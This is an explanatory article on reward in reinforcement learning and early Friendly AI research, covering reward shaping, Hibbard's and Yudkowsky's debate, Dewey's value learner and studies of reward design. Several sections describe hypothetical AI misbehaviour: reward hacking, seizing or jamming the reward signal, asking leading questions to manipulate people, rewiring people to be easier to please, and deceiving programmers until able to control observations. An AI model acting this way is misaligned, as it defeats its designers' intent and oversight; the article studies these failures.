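# Does Friendly AI Research Have a Theory of Reward for Machines?

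## What is a machine's reward, and what would count as a theory of it?

In artificial intelligence, a reward is a number that scores what a system has just done. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm changes the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go, chess and poker, to control the cooling of data centres, and to refine large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In each case somebody has to choose the reward function, the rule that turns what happened into a number. This rule is usually a piece of code or another trained model.

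Research on making very capable AI benefit people was called Friendly AI from about 2001. The vocabulary changed in 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November, according to a history of the term in the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Most people now call the field AI alignment or AI safety. Whether it has a theory of reward, or only methods for engineering one case at a time, depends on what a reward does in training and on what counts as a theory.

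### The reinforcement learning loop

Training happens in small steps. At each step, the system is in some state, *s*. For a cleaning robot, this might be its position, the dirt in view and how full its bin is. The robot takes an action, *a*, such as moving left or switching on the suction. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. The world then moves to a next state, *s′*, and the reward function outputs a number, *r*. The training algorithm updates the policy using the record of state, action, reward and next state, and the loop repeats. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next stretch of text, and the reward may arrive only once, when the answer is complete.

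An action that earns nothing now can open the way to large rewards later. The algorithm therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives the standard definition:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Murphy explains that it can be read as an assumption about lifespan, with a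 probability of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. Changing the discount factor therefore changes the task, even if the reward function stays the same.

Since the return lies in the future, many algorithms work with an estimate of it. The value function, *V*(*s*), is a learned estimate of the return to expect from state *s*. A simple rule for learning it is

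*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + η[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)],

where η (eta) is a small step size. Suppose a robot's estimate for a doorway is 2. It moves from there into a room with an estimate of 3 and earns a reward of 1 on the way, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The reward plus the discounted estimate for the room comes to 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, which is 1.7 above the old figure for the doorway. The rule adds a tenth of the difference, and the doorway now stands at 2.17. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to a better return than usual.

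In their standard forms, both kinds of algorithm use the reward to change the system between actions. After training stops, the policy keeps choosing actions, and nobody needs to compute a reward.

### A robot that spills its dirt

The loop can work as intended and still produce a bad cleaner. For example, the robot might be cleaning a room of three squares with one piece of dirt on each. At each step it can collect a piece, stand still, or tip out a full bin, which puts a piece back on every square. It earns 1 for each piece it collects, and γ is 0.9.

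If the robot cleans the room and then stops, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it keeps cleaning and tipping out the bin forever, it receives the same 2.71 in every round of four steps, and each round counts for 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 as much as the one before. The total is 2.71 / (1 − 0.6561), or 7.88. Spilling gives almost three times the return, so a better learning algorithm would only learn to spill sooner.

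An early version of this example appears in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, where Russell and Norvig (1995) warned of an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. A later version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, has the agent dump its dirt on the floor, as here, and proposes fixing the problem by awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. This change reverses the result in the three-square room.

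| Reward | Return from cleaning once and stopping | Return from cleaning and spilling without end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each piece of dirt collected | 2.71 | 7.88 |
| 1 for each clean square at each step | 27.1 | 15.2 |

Only the comparison along each row matters, since the two rewards use different scales. *Intelligent Agents* concludes that designers should measure what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. That is good advice, but it leaves designers with a lot to decide. Russell and Norvig point out that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt, which is why people use the worse measure. A score for average cleanliness also can't distinguish a robot that does a mediocre job all day from one that cleans furiously and then takes long breaks, and somebody has to decide which is better.

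### Reward, utility, goals and learned aims

Discussions of reward often conflate the reward signal, a utility function, what the designers want, and whatever the trained system ends up pursuing.

The reward signal is just the number that reaches the training algorithm. For example, a sensor in the robot's nozzle registers a piece of dirt and a program adds 1. The size of the number means nothing in isolation. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change which policies are best. Adding the same amount to every reward is also harmless if all runs from a given state last equally long. If a run can end early, adding a constant can change which policy is best. With a reward of −1 for each step in a maze, the best policy is to take the fastest way out, but adding 2 to each of those rewards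 makes it best never to leave.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent uses to choose. It is easily confused with reward because the mathematics is shared. Murphy describes picking the policy with the highest expected return as an instance of maximising expected utility. But utility corresponds to the return over a whole run, not to a single reward. Knox matches the terms in the same way, with fitness as the counterpart in evolutionary algorithms and cost, with its sign reversed, in control theory. Utility and reward also have different roles inside a machine, since an agent consults its utility function before acting, to compare the outcomes it foresees, while a reward comes after the act and changes the policy. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward for picking up trash does not indicate to the system how good it is to have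 the trash put away, but strengthens whatever computations led the system to recognise trash and go after it. Turner makes this claim for many set-ups, not all. Some systems learn a model of the world and an estimate of the reward, then search for the actions with the best predicted return. In such a system the estimated reward does work much like a utility function.

The designers' goal is a fact about people. Knox connects it to reward by defining a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the human stakeholder does. Gambles make this definition hard to satisfy. Suppose a self-driving car's return is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Those three outcomes are in the right order, but a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50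 = 4. That beats staying parked, and few owners would agree. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 before parking came out ahead. The definition also assumes that the stakeholder has a consistent ranking, and it does not settle whose ranking counts when an owner and a neighbour disagree. Researchers use "true reward" for a reward that would capture what the designers want, and "proxy reward" for the imperfect one that the system receives.

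The last item is the trained system's aims, if it has any. Suppose that the dirt in every training room consisted of dark specks on pale tiles. A policy that seeks out dirt and a policy that seeks out dark specks would then earn the same return, so no update could favour one over the other. The two would behave differently in a house with a carpet patterned with dark specks. This can happen as easily with the true reward as with a proxy, because the cause is what the training rooms had in common. A trained system may also have no real aims, only many habits that worked in training.

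### Engineering and theory

People built bridges long before they had the science of mechanics. A builder could put up a bridge, load it, strengthen whatever cracked and pass on rules of thumb, and many of those bridges stood for centuries. Mechanics let builders calculate from the span and materials what load a bridge would bear before building it, and state the assumptions behind the calculation.

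Reward engineering, the craft of building a reward that produces the wanted behaviour in a particular system, mostly follows the older method. In the usual procedure, as Knox describes it, a designer writes a candidate reward, chooses a learning algorithm, trains a policy, and, if the behaviour looks wrong, changes the reward and repeats. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Rewards designed this way can fit the trial conditions too closely. Knox reports that a reward function that gives the best performance in one learning context can do worse than others in another, for instance when the learning algorithm changes.

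Reinforcement learning has a great deal of theory, but most of it takes the reward as given. It concerns how to find a policy with a high return, how fast an algorithm learns and when its estimates converge. Murphy remarks that the whole approach "relies on the user to define the reward function". A theory of reward would consist of general principles for predicting, before training a system, which rewards would lead to which aims and behaviour, and for explaining why.

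The case for a theory of reward rests on systems whose failures people might not recognise, or might not get a second chance to correct. Trial and error is enough where failures do little harm and are easy to see, as when a robot spills something on the floor. MIRI set a stricter standard with smarter-than-human systems in mind. Designers need a system that seems to work and also "a solid theoretical understanding of why that confidence is justified". A partial theory could fall short of that standard and still be useful, so the list below breaks the demand into questions that research can answer separately. The list is this reference's own yardstick, not an agreed standard of the field.

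1. Which goals can a reward express? The reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture every goal. An instruction such as "never clean the same room twice running" already makes trouble for a Markov reward, one that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, unless the state includes a record of which room came last.
2. How accurate must a reward be to be safe to optimise? A dirt sensor that is wrong once in a hundred readings may do no harm in a clumsy robot. A more capable one might find the hundredth case and exploit it, which is a form of reward hacking: scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not want.
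3. Where can the right reward come from? Designers can write it by hand, or try to infer it from what people do and from the judgements they give. An answer would state what each source can and cannot supply.
4. What keeps the reward process intact? The nozzle sensor is a physical object in the same room as the robot. A robot that can jam it so that it registers dirt all day has no need of a floor.
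5. What aims does training on a reward produce? This is the matter of the dark specks, and an answer would have to cover the learning algorithm and the training situations as well as the reward.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The robot's makers could know the true reward and have a sensor that nothing can jam, and still end up with a machine that scrubs carpets because of their pattern.

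A sixth question is whether reward affects the machine's welfare, so that a long run of negative rewards might be bad for the system that receives them. It is disputed whether a theory of reward should include this question. One reason to leave it out is that a theory could predict behaviour completely without answering it. The reason to include it is that two rewards that train exactly the same behaviour might still differ morally, if a machine can fare well or badly and reward affects how it fares.

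## Did early friendly AI researchers have a theory of reward?

In 2001 two researchers published different plans for making a highly intelligent machine safe. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted to choose carefully what reinforces the machine's learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, designed a machine that would not use reinforcement signals. By about 2015 most of the field, including Hibbard, had moved away from reward. Researchers had good arguments about how rewards fail, but far fewer ideas about what should replace them.

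### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard's proposal began as an alternative to rules. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots are always ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A follow-up, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), added that letting machines judge their own cases would provide no safeguard, while human judges would be swamped. Animals learn from built-in values such as eating and avoiding pain, and Hibbard thought designers could give machines a different set.

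Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. Researchers today would call the first machine a reward model, meaning a model trained to predict how good something is and then used as the reward function.

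Hibbard warned in the same column against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, and it rises to 0.85 if the third person dies. In a later message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard proposed counting people after death at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the death lowers the average to 0.57, so the machine has no reason to cause it. Hibbard also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness, so that the machine would concentrate on people who were doing badly. These proposals are modest, but they concern which reward would work.

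### Learning without a reward signal

In the design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated pleasure and pain as evolution's way of giving feedback to animals that could not reason. Pain makes an animal less likely to repeat whatever led to the harm. A mind that understands its own workings could make the same correction on purpose. For example, an AI crossing a room gets distracted, slips on a banana peel, and works out that the distraction delayed it. Because it wants to get across the room, it gives less priority to the heuristics that distracted it and more to the ones that had suggested watching the floor.

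A more primitive AI could not reason about itself in this way, but Yudkowsky argued that it could rely mostly on probability theory. In his main example, an AI wants to cause a loud noise, which it values at 100. It has watched a thunderstorm and is 80% confident that flashes of light cause noise. If they do, a flash produces noise 95% of the time. The AI can flash its monitor, an action it values at −1. Leaving aside the small chance of real lightning, the expected value of the noise from a flash is 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, so the AI flashes its monitor, but it hears nothing.

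In 4 of 100 equally likely cases, flashes cause noise but this one failed, and in 20, flashes do not cause noise. The AI's confidence that flashes cause noise therefore falls to 4/24, or about 17%, and another flash is worth about 16. After a second failure, its confidence is about 1%. A third flash would be worth 0.94, too little to justify flashing again, so the AI stops, having learned from failure without anything like pain or frustration.

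The evidence here changes the AI's belief about cause and effect, whereas a reward would have changed its policy. The value of the noise stays at 100 throughout. This protects the AI's goals from its own learning, but somebody still has to choose that value. In the full design, actions get their value from serving a final goal, Friendliness, and the AI learns about Friendliness partly by treating its programmers' statements as evidence. By the 2006 exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky no longer stood by these proposals. He wrote, "It is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right," and could not offhand name a positive proposal in the document that was correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information.

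The criticisms have held up better. Some people had argued that any indicator of success becomes a machine's real goal, so an AI with a counter for achieved goals would eventually just increase the counter. Yudkowsky called this argument the "wirehead fallacy". An AI that compares possible futures judges them by its current goals, and a future with a huge counter but unmet goals scores badly.

Something similar had already happened in Eurisko, a weaker system that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko scored its own rules by their worth, and one rule reached nearly the maximum score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat responded by putting some of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought that this would work for early systems but not for a mature AI that rewrites itself, which would have to recognise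 such a change as damage. Yudkowsky's reasoning is a real piece of theory, but it covers only machines whose goals are about the world. If a machine's goal is the counter itself, the same reasoning implies that the machine will try to manipulate the counter.

### Tiny smiling faces

In December 2002, in the SL4 mailing list thread *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a Friendly AI would have no positive or negative reinforcement in Hibbard's sense. His better-known objection, from May 2003, was that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices (quoted in Hibbard 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The machine would seem to work until it could replace people. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, the mannequins became molecular pictures of smiley faces that filled the galaxy.

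Yudkowsky (2008) gave the argument in full in *Magical Categories*. It contains two objections, the first of which is about labels. Suppose the training photographs show smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. Years later the machine encounters a molecular smiley face. The labels it has seen fit both a rule that counts this as a smile and a rule that does not. There are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels into two classes, and no realistic set of labels could rule out more than a tiny fraction of them. What the machine learns therefore depends on how it generalises. The reward model has the same problem as the robot that learned to chase dark specks instead of dirt.

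The second objection applies even if the machine has learned exactly what people mean by a smile. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a face into a permanent smile and make copies. Better labels do not help, because the machine already recognises smiles correctly.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered the first objection by arguing that reinforcement learning is a framework, not a particular algorithm, so stories about a crude neural network prove little. The scenario also seemed contradictory to him, since it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could tell two things apart without classifying them as people would wish. Hibbard responded that people largely agree about what a human is, and that an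 intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its classifications were reinforced for matching theirs.

By then Hibbard had also given up hard-wiring. In a message from earlier that June, also in *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) quoted a 2004 design with two sets of learning processes. The first set would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. The second would learn behaviour, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. Yudkowsky responded in *Magical Categories* that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

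Later systems support Hibbard's view that a machine could learn the category. A present-day language model, when asked, will not classify a microscopic smiley face as a happy person, although nobody labelled that case for it. But this does not answer the second objection, which concerns a machine that classifies correctly.

Hibbard eventually conceded something close to the second objection, though not to Yudkowsky. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and said that this made the smiley-face argument moot. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. A machine that alters people until they are content seems little different from one that fixes their faces in a smile, since both recognise their target correctly but produce it in a way nobody wanted.

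*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out a replacement that keeps human satisfaction but changes whose judgement counts. Suppose the AI could drug someone into being perfectly happy to lie on the floor for life. The person would rate that life 0 today but 1 after being drugged. If the AI's utility depends on the later rating, it gains by using the drug. Hibbard's design uses today's rating, as estimated from a model of the person, so the AI gains nothing from the drug. The design also averages only over people who exist at the start, which removes the incentive to create new people who are easily pleased. The drawback is that values could stay fixed while people change, so Hibbard considered periodic updates.

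### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), one of the two works Hibbard credited, made a general case against reward. Designers attach rewards to the results they want, but an agent built to maximise expected reward pursues those results only while they are the best way to get the reward. In Hibbard's summary, such agents will change their environments to collect the most reward without doing what their designers intended. Changing the reward function changes which events trigger the reward, but the agent's only goal is still to obtain it.

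Dewey's alternative is an agent that tries to maximise a utility function without knowing for certain which one is right. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σₕ *P*₁(*h* | *past*, *a*) × Σᵤ *P*₂(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*).

- *h* is a complete possible history: everything the agent will have seen and done by the end of its run. The first sum covers all such histories.
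- *P*₁(*h* | *past*, *a*) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and the choice of *a*. This is the agent's model of the world.
- *U* is a candidate utility function, and *U*(*h*) is the number it assigns to the whole history. The second sum covers all the candidates.
- *P*₂(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, judged by the evidence that *h* contains.

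The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone assigns a 60% chance to your wanting the sandwich at work and 40% to your wanting it at home. A correct delivery is worth 1 at work but only 0.5 at home, because the sandwich arrives there cold, and a delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing. Flying straight to work has an expected utility of 0.6. Asking first lowers utility by 0.1 but lets the drone go to the right place, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7. So the drone asks, although nobody programmed it to ask questions or rewarded it for asking.

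The formula contains no reward. Designers could still send the agent a reward, but it would count only as evidence about *U*, like your answer to the drone. The agent would then gain nothing by producing the signal itself, provided that *P*₂ gives no weight to signals the agent produces.

Dewey left it to the designers to specify, through *P*₂, what counts as evidence about the utility function. The old problem of finding the right reward therefore reappears in the choice of *P*₂, and so does the problem of manipulation. Suppose the drone can ask "You'd like it at work, wouldn't you?", to which you always say yes. If *P*₂ treats every answer as true, the leading question has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the drone prefers it to the honest one. If *P*₂ accounts for how the drone asked, the answer provides no information, the leading question has an expected utility of only 0.6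 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the drone prefers the honest question.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied this kind of manipulation. An agent that learns values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn others and whether it interferes with the process. Armstrong found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, as Dewey's do, but thought this class might be too narrow. The solution covers how an agent should treat evidence about values, but not which evidence reveals them.

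Little had been written in AI safety about value learning, the field's central positive idea. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group, called Dewey's paper "the main thing written" on the subject.

### Utility functions at MIRI

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, dealt with reward in a footnote. When they wrote about an AI's goal system, they had in mind a future design with a utility function over states of affairs, not a reinforcement learning agent, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". They wrote that such an agent might hijack its reward function, and that it might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

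Moving from reward to utility deals with the problem of a machine seizing its own signal, but the rest of Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter shows that it leaves open what the machine should value. A very powerful machine with a utility function for minimising suffering could painlessly kill everyone. If it aimed to satisfy human desires, it might find it easiest to rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground, the same problem Hibbard had found with rewarding satisfaction. Muehlhauser and Helm could only recommend pursuing theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

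Soares and Fallenstein (2014) took the same view of reward in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and gave more detail. They considered agents that score well when the reward depends on what they observe. Such agents would probably find ways to control their observations, and punishing them for trying would only encourage them to deceive their programmers until they could succeed. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a measure of success has to depend on what happens in the world. Even then, a goal as concrete as making diamonds is hard to specify, because the designers describe diamond in terms of atoms and the machine's model of physics may not contain atoms in any recognisable form.

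Value specification was one of six research topics in the agenda, and four of the others concerned how to build agents that reliably pursue any goal at all. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that a machine might learn human intentions from examples, just as a program can learn to recognise cats even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. They saw the same problem as in Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example, since an agent trained on scenes of happy humans labelled "good" might build simple animatronics that mimic happiness. They wanted a system that would notice what its examples left open and ask its operators about it. They also called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, "a good start".

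Soares and Fallenstein did not think that greater intelligence would make a machine do what its makers intended. People know that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. Similarly, a machine could understand its makers' intentions and have no motive to act on them. This is a better reply to Hibbard than the claim that a machine would misclassify smiles, and the skill of modern language models does not weaken it. But Soares and Fallenstein presented all of this as a list of open technical problems, which contains no principle for choosing a reward or a utility function.

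### A theory of failure

The texts largely support the view that early friendly AI researchers argued against reward, moved to utility functions, and so had a theory of why reward fails but not of which reward would work. Yudkowsky's own remark that it was easier to say what was wrong also supports this view. The view needs two qualifications.

One argument that they did is that explaining how designs fail also limits which designs can work. If agents seize any signal they can reach, designers should score the state of the world instead. If agents change people to make them easier to please, designers need a standard of judgement that the agents cannot change. These conditions apply to rewards as much as to utility functions, and they rule out many candidates without determining which one to use.

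Some people did keep working on positive proposals. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard objected to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's claim that teaching an AI good goals by reward and punishment "may be no easier" than writing them down. Hibbard thought this too pessimistic about machines learning human values, and argued in a 2012 paper that translation programs that learned from large samples of real language had beaten ones built on linguists' rules. That comparison looks good now. Hibbard developed it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), whose title page lists MIRI as one of the author's two affiliations, so this work was not outside the field. Dewey also returned to the engineering of rewards in 2014.

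Neither Hibbard nor Dewey had a theory of how training turns a reward into an aim. Dewey assumed that a machine built on reward would care about reward. His argument, and the footnote by Muehlhauser and Helm, apply to an agent that plans ahead to maximise reward, but most training does not start with such an agent and, as Turner argues, need not produce one. Hibbard's 2001 description of values that reinforce behaviour is closer to how engineers train language models today, but he assumed that a machine rewarded for human happiness would come to care about human happiness.

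## How are rewards built in practice?

Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014) states the principle that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the wanted behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. A program that plays Go can only place stones on a board, so a reward for winning can lead to little unwanted behaviour. A household robot has many more ways to earn a high return, and its designers cannot list them all in advance.

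Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, adopted Dewey's term in Arbital's *Reward engineering* and stated a precise version of the problem. A learner acts, and an evaluation process turns a record of its actions into a reward between 0 and 1. The process can query, as often as necessary, a supervisor that is smarter than the learner and makes good decisions. The task is to choose a process under which the learner's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Designers rarely have such a supervisor, but even under these assumptions Christiano found a serious weakness in each of three methods.

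In direct supervision, the supervisor scores the learner's work. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the learner copies an existing one with a few changes. The learner has information about which picture it copied, but the supervisor might have to compare the drawing with every picture in existence to detect the copying. Christiano suggested letting the supervisor see how the learner produced the drawing, or training the learner to explain how it did so, though an honest explanation may lower the learner's score.

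In imitation learning, the learner earns reward for behaving like the supervisor. This goes wrong when the learner is less skilled than the supervisor. A supervisor that stacks blocks quickly might topple the tower one time in a hundred, while the learner topples it every time at that speed. The learner should stack slowly, but the supervisor never does, so the learner has no example of slow stacking to imitate.

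Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the supervisor's behaviour and uses it to score the learner. If the supervisor's towers are always both tall and stable, they don't show whether height or stability matters more when the learner can't achieve both. The inferred reward function can also wrongly reward a copied drawing, just as a direct supervisor can.

### Rewards written by hand

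In the oldest method, a programmer writes a formula that calculates the reward without a supervisor. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how this worked in three well-known game-playing systems. In Go, the reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. Even this simple reward required the programmers to choose a version of the rules that a computer could score, because versions disagree about who has won in a few rare positions.

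OpenAI rewarded its program for the video game Dota 2 with a weighted sum of many signals from the game. People who knew the game well chose the weights and later adjusted them a handful of times. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and stalled partway through for a while. Sony first rewarded its Gran Turismo racing program for progress around the track. The program learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward without risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

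The Dota and Gran Turismo teams both used reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the learner towards the real goal. Shaping speeds up learning because the learner gets useful feedback before its first win. It can also change the task. For example, a robot in a hall has to pass through a corridor and then a kitchen to reach its charging dock, three moves in all. It earns 1 for reaching the dock, which ends the run, and γ is 0.9. A designer adds 0.5 for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock. The robot can then collect 0.5 every second move by walking back and forth between the hall and the corridor, which has a higher return than docking.

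Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this problem. The designer gives each state *s* a potential, Φ(*s*), which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Adding *F* to any reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however bad the estimates are. In the example, suppose the potential is minus the number of moves left, so the hall has −3, the corridor −2, the kitchen −1 and the dock 0. Moving from the hall to the corridor earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and moving back earns −0.7.

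| Reward | Return from going straight to the dock | Return from walking back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the dock | 0.81 | 0 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for each move closer | 2.17 | 2.63 |
| The same, plus potential-based shaping | 3.81 | 3.00 |

The shaping adds exactly 3 to both routes, so docking stays ahead by 0.81. Both routes gain the same amount because the potentials of intermediate states cancel when the shaping rewards are written out as a sum, as in *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design. Each of these potentials is added once and subtracted once, so after *T* steps only γ*ᵀ*Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. The term Φ(*s*₀) depends on where the robot started, which no policy can change. The term γ*ᵀ*Φ(*s_T*) is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential, and it approaches zero if the run never ends.

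Without that condition on the final state, a run could also end in a dead end with a potential of 5, and the leftover term would favour the dead end over the dock. *F* is also the only safe form if the designer knows nothing else about the task. As *Robusta* (2021) restates this half of the theorem, for any other shaping reward there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the shaping is suboptimal without it.

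This is a theory of reward on a small scale, because it explains, before any training, why one bonus is harmless and another may not be. It also lets designers use sources they don't fully trust. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a system that gets its potentials from a model that estimates from images how close the learner is to its goal. If the estimates are poor, learning may be slow, but the best policy stays the same. The guarantee also covers potentials that change during training, although Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know how fast a shaping reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

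The theorem preserves whatever task the original reward defines, even a badly defined one, so it would preserve the spilling robot's preference for spilling just as it preserves docking.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Designers often do not use the theorem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and developed eight checks for faults in a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning of a possible fault.

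| Fault to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 in the detailed group discussed a guarantee |
| A ranking of trips that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Too much tolerance for risk | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17 |
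| A loophole that the learner can find | No disasters, but one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| A missing outcome | No count; ignoring passengers' comfort is an example |
| An outcome that counts twice | No count; separate penalties for collisions and for repairs are an example |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their design process did this |
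| An incomplete published description | 9 of 10 papers |

A car that crashes halfway can outscore a parked one if the reward for progress is too large. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 40 for a crash. Crashing after 5 kilometres leaves it with 10 points, while staying parked earns nothing.

The published rewards do worse on the check for risk. Take the self-driving car from the start of this report, with a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and parking have the same average return when the car completes five trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published rewards and compared the results with estimated crash rates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed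 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would have scored better by driving than by staying parked.

One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less. A light crash penalty also has a practical justification. If the penalty is too large, a car that still drives badly may correctly learn not to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept this, but would deal with it by starting from a better policy or by phasing in the full penalty during training as temporary shaping. The final reward should still express how much risk people accept.

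Most of these checks need only arithmetic, which makes the failure rates more striking. The loophole check is harder to use because, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour in complex traffic. The two tests with the worst results also needed only three imagined trips, so passing them would be weak evidence about the rest of a car's driving.

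### Designing by trial and error

In the same project as the survey in which 92% of practitioners reported using trial and error, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how trial and error affects rewards. Their paper, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It becomes hungry again after any step without eating. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

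A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such functions, training ten agents on each and ranking the functions by the true score their agents accumulated during training. They changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agents trained with one of the functions spent about 94,000 steps without hunger during training when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

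Some of this is expected, since changing the discount factor changes which policy is best. But in a smaller test with 107 reward functions, the rankings were also nearly unrelated for most pairs of learning algorithms. This makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward usually suits the algorithm its designers used while tuning it.

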